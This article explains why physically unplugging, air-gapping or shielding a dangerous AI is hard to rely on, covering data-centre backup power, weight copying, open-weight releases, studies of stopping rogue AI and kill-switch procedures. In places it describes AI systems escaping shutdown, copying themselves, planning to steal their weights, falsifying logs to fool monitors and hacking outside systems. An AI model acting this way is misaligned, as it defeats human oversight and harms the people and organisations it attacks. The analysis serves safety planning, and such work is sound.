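# Unplugging, air-gapping or shielding a powerful AI: why physical containment is hard to rely on

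## The belief that a dangerous AI could be unplugged or locked away

Unplugging, disconnecting and shielding are three physical measures that people propose for controlling an artificial intelligence (AI) system that turns out to be dangerous. Unplugging cuts the system's electricity or otherwise ends its programs. Disconnecting removes its link to the internet and every other network, which creates an air gap. Shielding encloses the computer in a Faraday cage, a box or room of conducting material that weakens the electromagnetic fields passing through it, including radio waves. All three measures rest on the idea that an AI runs on machines that people own and can switch off, disconnect or enclose like any other appliance.

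The idea often comes up when non-specialists discuss AI risk. In *Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a speaker who visited the UK's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office recounts that one of the officials' key questions was whether they could just unplug a system that got too dangerous. Specialists raise the idea too, and some of the best-known writing on AI risk includes replies to it.

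### What each measure does

An off switch, an air gap and a Faraday cage do different jobs, though people often treat each as a stronger version of the one before. An off switch, or kill switch, is any means of stopping an AI system, from ending a program to cutting a building's electricity. Once stopped, the system produces nothing useful. An air gap or a Faraday cage leaves the system running but limits what it can reach. This is called containment, which means keeping a running AI from affecting the world except through channels its operators allow. Operators contain a system instead of turning it off because they want something from it, such as a design or a test result.

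Off switches and containment are also needed at different times. Somebody uses an off switch after seeing trouble, so it has to work at that moment and on everything that is running. Containment has to be in place beforehand and hold for as long as the system runs. A laboratory can use both by running a model behind an air gap with a technician near the circuit breaker.

A Faraday cage supplements an air gap but cannot replace it. An air gap removes connections built to carry data, such as network cables and Wi-Fi, while a Faraday cage weakens electromagnetic fields, whether or not anybody meant them to carry data. A caged computer is still online if a network cable runs out through the wall, and an uncaged computer with no network connection still gives off faint fields, as all working electronics do.

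A fourth measure, the sandbox, gets mixed up with these. A sandbox uses software to restrict what a program can reach while it runs on shared hardware. From inside, a sandbox with no internet access may look just like an air gap, but the hardware is still connected to a network, and only software rules keep the program from reaching that network.

### From Turing to Trump

The proposal to cut the power is about as old as the electronic computer. In *Can digital computers think?*, a talk for the BBC's Third Programme, Alan Turing (1951) considered what would follow if machines came to think better than people. He suggested that people might keep them subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", but thought the human species ought to feel greatly humbled even then. Given the plural "moments", Turing seems to have had in mind a way of staying in control over time,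 more than a single emergency stop.

Stuart Russell (2019), in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, quotes this passage and comments that Turing did not put much faith in the idea. That overreads Turing a little. He wrote "even if we could", which leaves open whether the switch would work, and went on to a point about human pride. Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, is more reliable on what his own colleagues think. He calls "we can always just switch it off" perhaps the most common response to AI risk among AI researchers. He answers that a superintelligent system, one well beyond human ability, would have foreseen being switched off and acted to prevent it.

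The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed unplugging and disconnecting an AI, though not shielding it, in his 2015 TED talk *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*. He spent about two minutes answering a series of fallback proposals. He said that shutting the system off may be hard once people depend on it, and asked where the off switch to the internet is. He also asked why chimpanzees and Neanderthals, who "certainly had reasons", never switched off humanity. His explanation was that humans are an intelligent adversary who can anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligent system would do this better.

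People could put the AI in a secure software environment, but human hackers find bugs in such software all the time. Unplugging the network cable would create an air gap, but human hackers routinely cross air gaps by social engineering, which means deceiving people into giving access. Bostrom also suggested, more speculatively, that a system might produce radio waves from its own circuitry, or feign a malfunction to manipulate the programmers who inspect it. A Faraday cage is the obvious next step against the radio waves, but he did not discuss one.

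Bostrom supported his argument with analogies, thought experiments and the record of human hacking. These are enough to support his cautious conclusion, that people "should not be confident" of keeping a superintelligence locked up, but not the stronger claim he made a moment later, that it will get out sooner or later. IBTimes went further in *AI expert Nick Bostrom*, reporting that he believes the first AI to surpass humans will be impossible to switch off. He had said that switching it off is "not necessarily so easy".

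President Donald Trump has since expressed this belief. On 2 September 2026 the broadcaster Bev Turner asked him about the worst case, in which machines that think for themselves turn against humanity, and whether there were guardrails. "We'll always have something to stop them, right? We'll have a little gear," he answered, according to Roll Call's transcript, *Bev Turner of GB News Interviews Donald Trump* (2026). He did not say what the gear would be. Within two weeks he called AI risks a "hoax" and described himself as a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI, according to ABC News's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026).

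### The belief at its strongest

The best case for the belief starts from physics. Every step of a computation moves electric charge and gives off heat, and a processor that loses power stops almost at once, however intelligent the program running on it. A chess program that beats every grandmaster makes no further moves after a spectator pulls its plug. Information also needs something physical to carry it, so an AI can't send or receive messages if every carrier is blocked.

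People also start with large advantages. They design the chips, own the buildings, control the substations and fuel deliveries, and replace the parts that fail. An AI that needs all of this looks more dependent on people than able to overpower them.

Neither Bostrom nor Russell disputes that cutting the power stops a computer. Bostrom mimed choking on stage to show that humans have an off switch too, and argued that a less intelligent rival, such as chimpanzees, will not necessarily manage to use it. But people are in a much stronger position with computers, at least at first, than chimpanzees are with humans. Chimpanzees did not design humans, cannot inspect their plans and do not supply their air.

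Cutting the power to a computer stops it from computing, but a modern AI system seldom runs on just one computer.

### What a modern AI physically is

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots is stored as a file. The file holds the model's weights, a very long list of numbers set through training, in which a computer repeatedly adjusts the numbers until the model does well on huge amounts of text and other data. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A stored file does nothing and needs no electricity, so it is still there after a power cut.

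To run the model, an operator loads the weights into the memory of specialised chips, often several because one cannot hold them all. Each running copy of the model is called an instance. The chips turn incoming text into numbers and combine those with the weights in a long chain of multiplications and additions. This produces a probability for each fragment of text that might come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next fragment. Thousands of instances can run at once from the same weights, and ending one does not affect the others.

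Most of these instances run in data centres, buildings that hold thousands of computers with their power supply and cooling. The company that developed the model may own the building or rent space in someone else's. A large service usually spreads its instances over many machines, and often over several sites, so that a fault in one place does not interrupt customers. Scribner (2026) writes in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, an article for the news site Axios, that companies could turn off individual servers, but for the strongest systems "there's no single plug to pull".

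The chat window is the part of an AI system that most people see, but closing it only ends the display. A phone or laptop usually sends the user's words to a data centre, which may be in another country, and shows the reply. The instance that wrote the reply goes on serving other people after the window is closed. Smaller models can run entirely on a laptop, and shutting down the laptop stops the instance running on it. *Can't we just unplug it?* warns against reasoning from this case, since software that matters in the world today is more often large, complex and networked.

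An agent is a model set up to pursue a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. Like a chatbot, the model produces only text, but some of that text is a request, for instance to open a web page or run a command. An ordinary program around the model carries out the request and returns the result as new input. This repeats until the task is finished or something stops it.

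An AI agent's weights may be in a data centre while its commands run on a customer's computer or on a server rented from a third company. Anyone who wants to unplug the agent or put it behind an air gap first has to decide which of these machines to disconnect.

### Five assumptions the belief needs

Operators end AI programs every day, so people can usually stop an AI system. Russell's colleagues make the stronger claim that people can *always* switch it off, and Trump said there will *always* be something. For that to be true of a dangerous system, several conditions besides the physical ones have to be met when people try to stop it.

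*Can't we just unplug it?* lists six properties that make any kind of system hard to unplug: speed, imperceptibility, robustness, dependence, defence and expansion. According to the essay, enough of any one of them may be sufficient. It focuses on how a system could be hard to unplug and mostly leaves aside whether the system would have a motive to resist. Most of the assumptions behind the belief that a dangerous AI could be unplugged are the opposites of these properties. The last assumption below draws more on Bostrom's talk.

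1. *People notice the danger in time.* Two things can go wrong here, and each can make up for the other. People who spot a meteorite years ahead can afford to respond slowly, and people with quick reactions may survive a flash flood that nobody forecast. Noticing also means more than knowing that a system is powerful. Its operators may understand exactly how capable it is and still see no reason to stop it, because they have not recognised what it is doing as harmful.

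2. *People can reach every running copy.* They have to know where each instance is and have some means of stopping it, which are separate tasks. Software engineers treat a single point of failure as a serious flaw in a design, and they plan for the case in which somebody pulls the power from one of their machines. For an air gap or a cage, the assumption takes another form: the copy inside is the only one that matters.

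3. *Those able to stop it will do so.* The "we" in "we could just unplug it" stands for particular people, such as a technician on shift, a chief executive or a minister. They must have the authority to act and must accept the cost. Once a system has become the basis of somebody's work or comfort, that person has a reason to oppose its removal. The essay's author expected attachment to AI companions to matter here as much as economic dependence.

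4. *The system cannot interfere beforehand.* This covers everything a system might do between the moment it starts running and the moment somebody reaches for the switch, including copying itself elsewhere or talking a member of staff out of acting. The assumption can hold for either of two reasons. The system may lack the ability to interfere, or it may have the ability and no tendency to use it. Evidence for one is not evidence for the other: a test of skill reveals little about what a system would do with the skill, and good behaviour in a weak system reveals little about a stronger one.

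5. *Stopping or sealing the system ends the harm, and a sealed system remains useful.* For the off switch, only the first half matters: whatever damage was under way must cease when the computing does, with nothing left running elsewhere and nobody still carrying out the system's instructions. For containment, both halves have to hold together. Operators who let nothing out of the box are paying to run a machine that they might as well have switched off, so in practice they read its answers and use some of them. Bostrom's example was a blueprint for an attractive new technology. People build it, outside the box and of their own accord, and it has a side effect that the system planned and they did not see.

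## What has to be stopped: programs, copies and electricity

Turning off an AI can mean ending one instance, revoking its accounts, withdrawing the model from service, deleting its weights or cutting the power to a building. Each of these stops something different and leaves something else intact.

If a company's purchasing agent starts ordering the wrong goods, ending that instance takes about a second. But the weights remain, other instances keep running from them, and the orders already placed still stand. The agent may also restart, because large computing services use supervising software that treats a stopped program as a fault and launches a replacement. If the agent kept notes on its task in a file, the replacement can continue from them. To keep the agent off, the company also has to change the supervising software's settings.

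The company could instead revoke the agent's accounts. The agent places orders by logging in to suppliers' websites with a password or digital key, and once the company cancels these, the suppliers' computers reject its requests. The instance keeps running but can no longer buy anything. This works even if nobody knows which machine the instance is on, though it misses any account that the company has forgotten or that somebody else issued.

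The model's developer can stop serving the model by ending every instance it runs and refusing new requests. That halts the purchasing agent, along with the work of every other customer who uses the model. The weights remain in storage, and staff could load them again within minutes. Any ordinary program the agent wrote also remains, and a short script that places an order every morning, for example, can run without an AI.

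Deleting every copy of the weights is the closest a developer can come to stopping a model permanently. Those copies include the main file, backups, snapshots the developer saved during training, and copies held by any cloud company that serves the model. Even then, the developer would still have the data and code to train a similar model, at great expense. Deletion also destroys evidence that investigators would want, so a developer might reasonably prefer to store the file securely instead.

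Cutting a building's power is harder than it sounds, and it stops every program inside, including those of unrelated customers. It wipes the chips' working memory but not the disks, and operators often set servers to restart automatically when the power returns.

### Electricity after the grid fails

A data centre can keep running after it is disconnected from the grid, because designers plan for grid failures. They put an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) between the grid and the computers, usually a bank of batteries with electronics that switch the computers to battery power as soon as the grid voltage sags. The batteries only need to last until diesel generators start. Some sites instead use a heavy flywheel, whose momentum drives a generator until a diesel engine takes over. The diesel generators can run for as long as they have fuel, and operators commonly store at least a day's worth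 and arrange for deliveries.

On 10 July 2024 this equipment operated on a large scale in Northern Virginia, which has one of the world's densest clusters of data centres. At about 7 p.m. a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt transmission line. The line's automatic controls tried several times to reconnect it, resulting in six faults in 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds. During the faults the local voltage fell to between 25 and 40 per cent of normal. About 1,500 megawatts of demand, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, disappeared from the grid.

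The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, investigated the incident. Its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* found that all of the lost demand came from data centres, whose own controls had moved them to backup power. The utility had disconnected none of it. Many sites used a scheme that counts voltage dips and typically switches the site to backup after three within a minute. The third dip came about 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 megawatts of demand dropped off the grid at that point. It stayed off for hours because under this scheme staff have to reconnect a site by hand.

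PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and neighbouring states, reported a larger event in the same region on 22 July 2026. After a single line failed, data centres drawing about 3,800 megawatts, nearly 4 per cent of all demand on PJM's system, switched to backup power. The first group to switch caused the grid's voltage to rise, and the high voltage then caused a second group to switch.

Both investigations looked at the event from the grid's side and did not count the computers that stayed on. Shalin Savalia, who designs data-centre power systems at Amazon Web Services, describes what happens inside a data centre in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*. A switch operates in a fraction of a cycle, the batteries take over, the generators get a signal to start, and "the facility keeps computing without dropping a transaction". Grid operators dislike it when data centres disconnect suddenly,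 and US regulators are drafting standards for how data centres behave during disturbances. Such rules could keep them on the grid through brief dips, but would not take away their batteries or generators.

A utility that opened a breaker to stop a dangerous AI would therefore set off the same response as the lightning arrester did. Whoever has the legal power to order the cut, the people on site are best placed to carry it out, because they can open the switches between the backup supply and the computers. Many data centres have an emergency power-off control that does this, intended for fires and electrical accidents. Without help from inside, the authorities would have to block fuel deliveries and wait for the supply to run out. The data centre would probably still shut down within days, because generators break down and cooling systems fail.

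Days may be enough time for the work to move elsewhere. Large services use failover: when one site stops responding, software sends requests to another. Joshua Keating noted in Vox that Claude and ChatGPT already run across multiple data centres. An instance that loses power loses its unfinished calculation, but a new instance at another site can continue the task if the record of it is on a disk there.

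### How long a copy takes

A system's weights can be copied to other sites even if it runs at only one. A trillion weights stored at one byte each make a file of one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. An ordinary data-centre link, carrying 10 billion bits per second, would transfer that file in a little over 13 minutes at full speed. At two bytes per weight, the transfer would take about 27 minutes. A real transfer would be somewhat slower, because disks and network software rarely keep up with the link.

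Operators can slow the transfer by limiting all outgoing traffic. At 10 megabits per second, the one-terabyte file would take more than nine days to leave, and staff would have time to notice. The limit would not stop an employee from carrying the file out on a portable drive.

Running a copy of a large model takes unusual hardware. The French company Mistral makes a model called Mistral Large 4, which has a trillion parameters (another word for weights). *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a compressed version runs on four of Nvidia's most powerful data-centre chips. That is far less hardware than a data centre has, but much more than a desktop or laptop has. Even some universities may find it impractical to run the model themselves, according to *Why Mistral's 1T model is a hedge against lock-in* (Ortiz, 2026). People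 searching for stray copies could start with the places that have such chips.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, doubt that a search would succeed. In *Can we just pull the plug?*, from the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they suggest that an escaped system might keep running in a rogue state's data centre, or work out how to run much smaller versions of itself on stolen computers. Both suggestions assume that the system is already very capable. The second also assumes that the smaller versions would keep enough of the original's ability to be dangerous, and they offer no evidence for this.

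### Weights that anyone can download

Some developers give away their models' weights, so nobody has to steal a copy. Mistral Large 4 is a recent example of these open-weight models. From 6 October 2026 Mistral offered it as a public preview that ran in the company's own European data centres. At that stage Mistral could have withdrawn the model from the public by shutting down the service.

On 29 October Mistral put the weights on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Mistral could delete that page or close its own service, but neither step would affect copies already downloaded. A downloaded copy runs without contacting Mistral, so the company cannot shut it down remotely and has no list of the machines running such copies. A court could forbid people to use the model, but the order would stop only those who obeyed it or were caught.

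Customers see this as an advantage. Guillaume Lample, Mistral's chief scientist, told Ortiz that companies defending themselves against hackers cannot risk relying on a model that "might disappear one day". Such companies have good reason to want a model that no supplier can switch off, but this would also make the model harder to stop if it turned out to be dangerous.

Developers can test a model before release and train it to refuse harmful requests. Mistral reports that its Large 4 model refuses 96.6 per cent of malicious requests about hacking, the highest rate it measured among open models. But people who have the weights can remove such refusals by training the model further. *Beyond the binary*, a report by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, concludes that open-weight models "cannot be contained" once released.

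The worry is about models later than Mistral Large 4, since nothing suggests that it would resist being switched off or act against its users. Open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones in late 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). If that gap holds and open-weight developers keep releasing their best models, a dangerous ability that first appears in a closed model could be on thousands of private machines about a year later.

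### Six properties that make a system hard to unplug

Backup power and spare copies are examples of robustness, one of the six properties that *Can't we just unplug it?* lists as obstacles to unplugging. The essay also considers who would have a reason to give a system each property. Developers have clear reasons to want robustness, and more or less clear reasons to want speed and dependence.

Robustness keeps a service available when parts of it fail, but it also makes the service harder to stop, and the essay offers no clear remedy for this. The essay uses "speed" to mean how quickly a system gains power. That speed could rise sharply if AI systems help to build better AI systems and each improvement hastens the next. Quicker ways to shut down servers would help a little, but the essay puts more weight on looking ahead and building cautiously.

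A system's developer may also come to depend on it, and Yudkowsky and Soares remark that it is hard to get companies to turn off their revenue streams. The essay recommends avoiding dependence on unproven systems, or planning in advance how to reduce the damage from shutting one down.

Developers have more mixed reasons to want imperceptibility, defence and expansion, but all three would help a system that was trying to stay on. Imperceptibility is hard to fix because researchers cannot reliably read a model's aims from its weights, and watching its behaviour shows only what it does in the situations they have observed. Interactions between many systems can also cause harm that nobody would have found by studying each system alone. Defence includes hacking, weapons, propaganda and legal protection. A system could keep some of these as a deterrent without ever using them.

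Expansion covers growth of any kind, including self-copying. If every copy makes one more copy each day, a single copy becomes about a thousand after ten days and about a million after twenty, with little to notice in the first week. The usual way to stop such growth is to remove the resources it needs, which for an AI means computers. The author doubted that licensing and monitoring computers would be enough once a self-copying system was loose. Expansion also tends to bring other properties, such as robustness, because a system with a million copies is hard to eliminate even if nobody planned it that way.

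The list is based mostly on analogies with things like wildfires, banks and computer viruses, and on no measurements, so it shows only how a system could become hard to unplug, not how likely that is. The case is strongest for the properties that developers add themselves, because it needs no assumption about what an AI wants and both the data centres in Virginia and the release of Mistral Large 4 support it.

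### A system that has already spread

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research institute RAND, considered what the United States could do within days, without waiting for allies, if an AI had spread to many countries and threatened people on a large scale. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) assesses three options: nuclear explosions in space, a shutdown of the internet, and other AI programs sent to fight the first one.

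A nuclear warhead that explodes high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that induces high voltages in wires and can destroy electronics. At its strongest, the pulse would put about 500 volts across an antenna one centimetre long. But buildings weaken it. Windowless metal siding reduces the field tenfold, and large data centres may well have comparable protection. The field is also strong only in a fairly small area beneath each explosion. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 warheads, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150.

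The pulses would do enormous harm to people. They could cripple power grids and communications that humans would need to fight back, while an AI with shielded machines or stored backups might recover. Other nuclear powers would see what looked like a first strike and might retaliate. Vermeer judged the option highly unattractive except in the most extreme circumstances, and possibly not viable even then.

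Shutting down the internet would leave the computers running but make it harder for copies of the AI to spread or coordinate. The US government could try to do this through the systems that direct traffic between networks, through the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses, or by physically disconnecting cables and exchange points.

The traffic systems have no central switch, and many of the companies that run the main networks are outside the United States. The directory may be easier to reach, because nine of the twelve organisations that run its top level have their headquarters in the United States. If they shut that level down, most lookups would still work for about a day because other computers keep copies of the directory. A capable AI might also use the numerical addresses directly. More than 600 undersea cables are active or planned, and there are over a thousand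 exchange points on land. Disabling the 10 or 20 busiest exchanges and key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but Vermeer thought a complete physical disconnection impossible in the time available.

Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to find and remove every copy, and organise the search without the internet. Meanwhile, the loss of the internet would disrupt finance, public safety, industry and the armed forces.

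The third option is to release other software to fight the AI. One kind, which Vermeer calls digital vermin, would copy itself from machine to machine and use up the computing power that the AI needs. Another, hunter/killer AI, would track down the AI's copies and delete them. The hunter could use whole data centres, while the AI it hunted might have to gather computing power from scattered, stolen machines. But to match a capable opponent, the hunter might need so much independence that people would lose control of it too. Vermeer thought these tools more likely to work than the pulses or the internet shutdown, but still highly speculative.

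He concluded that existing technical tools are unlikely to offer a reliable answer, that governments need to plan and coordinate before a crisis, and that preventing one matters most. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote more bluntly in issue 436 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, that humanity could expect to lose if it had to fight such a system today. He also objected that a hunter/killer program good enough to win would probably depend on a superintelligence already on humanity's side, which assumes that much of the problem is already solved.

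Vermeer's study is pessimistic partly because he assumed an AI that could survive without human maintainers and was already global, or about to be. He also considered only measures that one country could take alone, and left out local ones such as cutting power to data centres. He wrote that cutting the power to a group of data centres or a region would probably be better than a nuclear pulse where people can identify specific targets. The study is good reason not to count on an emergency stop for a system that has spread everywhere, but we can learn little from it about stopping a system that hasn't spread that far.

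RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) recommends that developers prepare "rapid and flexible" containment measures. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants had to advise an American president during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They identified establishing who or what was behind the attack as one of the main needs. Until officials know that, they can't know which machines to turn off.

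### One site, no copies, a willing operator

Unplugging works in some circumstances. For example, a laboratory could stop an unreleased model this way if it trained the model on its own machines, the weights and their backups have never left the building, no customer depends on the model, and the person in charge wants it off.

Staff first revoke the accounts of any agents so that they can't send anything more out. They then end the instances, disable the software that would restart them, and open the switches between the backup power supply and the computers. Within moments no instance is running anywhere, and none can start until somebody restores the power. For a longer stop, staff can take out the drives and lock them in a safe.

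Of the conditions for shutting down a powerful AI, the absence of other copies is the hardest to confirm, because copying a file leaves the original unchanged. Records of outgoing traffic help, since a terabyte transfer stands out on a link that normally carries little data. Strict rules about who may bring a drive into the building also help.

Developers come closest to these conditions before they share a model with anyone. Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 Nvidia chips in its own data centres. Until it let outsiders use the model, it could presumably have stopped every instance by acting on its own machines.

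## Who can order a shutdown, and when they would

Even a model that runs only on its developer's own machines keeps running until somebody decides to stop it. Stopping it loses sales and strands customers at once, while the harm this prevents might never have happened. A simple rule from decision theory is to stop the system when the probability of serious harm, multiplied by the size of that harm, exceeds the loss from stopping.

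Suppose that shutting down a service would cause an outage costing 100 million dollars, and that the harm people fear would cost 20 billion. Stopping the service makes sense once the probability of harm passes 0.5 per cent, which is the first cost divided by the second. Someone who is 98 per cent sure that the system is harmless should still stop it, because a 2 per cent chance of harm has an expected cost of 400 million dollars, four times the cost of the outage.

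The threshold depends on how much harm a shutdown would prevent and how much it would cost. If half the harm would happen anyway because another copy is running elsewhere, the threshold doubles to 1 per cent. A half-hour pause that costs 1 million dollars has a threshold of only 0.005 per cent, or one chance in 20,000, if it comes early enough to prevent the harm.

### Why the rule is hard to follow

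The rule requires a probability, but there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate one. In practice, staff work from alarms. Suppose one agent in 5,000 is doing something dangerous, and monitoring software flags half of the dangerous agents and 1 per cent of the harmless ones. Only about one alarm in a hundred would be real, because harmless agents are so much more common. That 1 per cent probability is still twice the threshold, so under the rule staff would stop the system at every alarm, even though about 99 stops in every hundred would interrupt harmless work. After fifty false alarms, few managers would spend another 100 million dollars on a stop.

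The absence of an alarm is weak evidence that an agent is safe. In the same example, it lowers the probability that the agent is dangerous only from one in 5,000 to about one in 9,900. Real monitors may do no better. Scribner reports that, by Anthropic's own account, the company's monitoring caught 50 per cent of malicious behaviour. When Anthropic tried 40 specially designed simulated attacks, its monitors missed half of them in all ten trials and caught only eight every time.

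These calculations assume that the system being monitored does not try to avoid detection. A system that can falsify its logs could produce the same clean record whether or not it was dangerous, so a clean record should not change anyone's estimate of the danger. Staff can instead look for evidence that the system cannot alter, such as traffic records that another company keeps. Those would show whether a lot of data had left the building, though not necessarily what it was.

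The rule also includes everyone's costs, while the people who can order a shutdown mostly consider their own. Suppose the operator bears the whole cost of the outage but expects to lose only 1 billion of the 20 billion dollars if the harm occurs, through lawsuits and lost business. Its threshold for shutting down is then 10 per cent, twenty times the threshold for society as a whole. At a 2 per cent risk, the company does better by keeping the system running, leaving others to bear most of the expected loss. An official who would be blamed for a disaster but lose nothing from an outage has the opposite bias, and may stop systems too readily.

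### Six rungs, from monitoring to the grid

If an operator does not stop a dangerous system, a government might try to. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) examined whether American authorities could do so by cutting the electricity. They ranked this as the most extreme of six responses because it is the least precise and the most costly.

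| Rung | Response | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor the activity | Developer, or the firm using the model | The system conceals what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2 | Voluntarily disconnect the network or revoke credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The agent holds passwords, keys or accounts that no human knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are already running on machines the developer does not control |
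| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5 | Force a network disconnection | Network carriers, internet exchanges, the data centre's landlord | Authorities must reach many private companies without missing a route, using untested or ill-suited legal powers |
| 6 | Disconnect the site from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers outside the United States |

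The authorities would need the sixth rung only if the earlier ones had failed. Colgan and colleagues give four ways this could happen. The developer may be unwilling to act, for commercial or legal reasons, or unable to, because the system is operating on its own. The system may have turned the developer's credentials and monitoring against the developer. Or people may not agree quickly enough that they have lost control. A capable system could bring about all four by deceiving, persuading or coercing the people who would otherwise stop it, so the white paper treats a combined failure as something an adversary would try to arrange.

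The paper illustrates this with a hypothetical case. A medium-sized firm licenses a leading developer's closed model, trains it further for commercial hacking work, and runs it as an agent on rented capacity in a shared data centre. The licence restricts what the firm may build and sell, but gives the developer no control over the modified agent or its hardware. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates new credentials for itself through the firm's verified billing account, so nobody has a full list of what it can reach. Then it starts extracting payments, which it calls consulting fees. The firm sees nothing wrong because the agent is giving it false logs.

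Colgan and colleagues chose to consider a moderately dangerous system on identifiable hardware. They accept that officials might quickly disregard legal obstacles if civilisation were threatened. In the moderate case those obstacles still matter, and they conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power fast enough. As Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug* (2026) explains, grid rules make no provision for suddenly disconnecting an industrial site in this kind of emergency. The rules also weren't designed for a computing facility that could harm people thousands of miles away.

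If the companies refuse to act, the realistic route is through the courts. Officials would first have to work out which building the agent was in. This could be hard because running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the possible sites are smaller, more numerous and less visible. Officials would then have to persuade a judge, and after that deal with the site's backup power.

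A footnote limits the argument further, to agents that could not quickly re-establish themselves elsewhere. According to the footnote, pulling the plug is unlikely to work if an agent can move to other computers faster than people can detect it and issue an order. The footnote also describes some agents as apparently able to transfer rapidly to almost any device. That seems too strong for an agent that depends on a very large model, since few devices can run one, although its scripts and stolen passwords could go almost anywhere. But copying the weights to another data centre may take only minutes, and a contested court order is likely to take much longer.

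The white paper analyses an imagined case under US law, and no court has tested its conclusion. The paper shows that officials should not rely on the grid to overrule an uncooperative company. If the data centre's operator is willing to help, officials do not need the grid.

### Why an operator might leave it running

Vermeer's study for RAND was pessimistic about stopping an AI that had spread around the world, but he is much more optimistic about stopping one at a single site. He tells Hall in the Scientific American article *What even is an AI kill switch?* that a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial": "You literally unplug a cable." He thinks local measures could have been enough for the incidents seen so far, but he doubts whether anybody would use them. A shutdown brings competitive and operational costs, he says, so even a company with a working switch has little incentive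 to use it.

A company that pauses its best model loses income to rivals that keep theirs running. Its staff may also find reasons to think a pause unnecessary. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Can we just pull the plug?* that companies have already done this when they saw models planning to steal their own weights, dismissing each case, for example because the model was too incompetent to succeed. Some of these judgements may have been right, since a model that cannot carry out a plan poses little immediate danger, but the companies also had a financial reason to reach them.

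Customers can also press a company to keep a model running. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed its predecessor, GPT-4o, from the menu in ChatGPT. Many users objected, including some who had come to think of GPT-4o as a friend, and in less than a week OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. It stayed in ChatGPT until February 2026. The users brought this about without any effort by the model. The withdrawal was an ordinary product change, though, and OpenAI might well have held firm if it had thought GPT-4o dangerous.

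Shutting down a model can also disrupt businesses that use it. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. *Kill switches in artificial intelligence*, an article from the British trade body NEPIC, complains that British users lost the models without warning.

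The June suspension is useful evidence because it was a real shutdown of leading models, and it worked. The government needed no access to Anthropic's servers or power supply, since the company complied. The suspension also shows that a shutdown can affect more people than it targets, since an order aimed at some users cut off all of them for more than two weeks. Firms that had built their daily work around the models had to find something else. *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* (McEachran, 2026) advises organisations to plan for such a shutdown. Companies with a tested fallback would lose less in an outage, so whoever applies the decision rule would have less harm to weigh against a shutdown.

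Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, told Hall that companies must decide in advance how they will respond when something goes wrong. Without the right policies, he said, "they have no prayer in a kill switch system". He prefers to think of a kill switch as a set of measures that can stop a system, isolate it or reduce its functions safely. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, finds the idea of a single switch reductive. Both want better monitoring, so that staff catch problems while they are small.

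### OpenAI's thirty minutes

OpenAI changed its procedure after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. A monitoring program now reads the agents' chain of thought, the working notes that a model writes before it acts, and alerts staff to anything that looks dangerous. Scribner reports that staff must then pause the activity unless they can identify the alert as a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, and the company eventually aims to make shutdowns for severe problems fully automatic.

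Because OpenAI's rule sets a time limit, the agent is paused if staff cannot agree, whereas under an ordinary procedure it would keep working while they investigated. A pause does little harm, so it can be worthwhile even when the probability of danger is very low. The engineer on duty also no longer has to prove to a manager that the danger is real.

The countdown starts only when the monitor raises an alert, though, and an agent whose written notes look innocent might never trigger one. Staff could also get used to dismissing alerts as false alarms, especially if most of them are. OpenAI could check for this by having someone outside the team review a sample of dismissed alerts.

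Other companies are building shutdown controls into their products. MuleSoft, which is part of the software company Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account, and then blocks the credentials that the agent needs. These finer controls make a stop less disruptive, so an operator has less reason to hesitate. MuleSoft says the stop holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but this is the vendor's own claim and covers only credentials that the product manages.

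### The American bill

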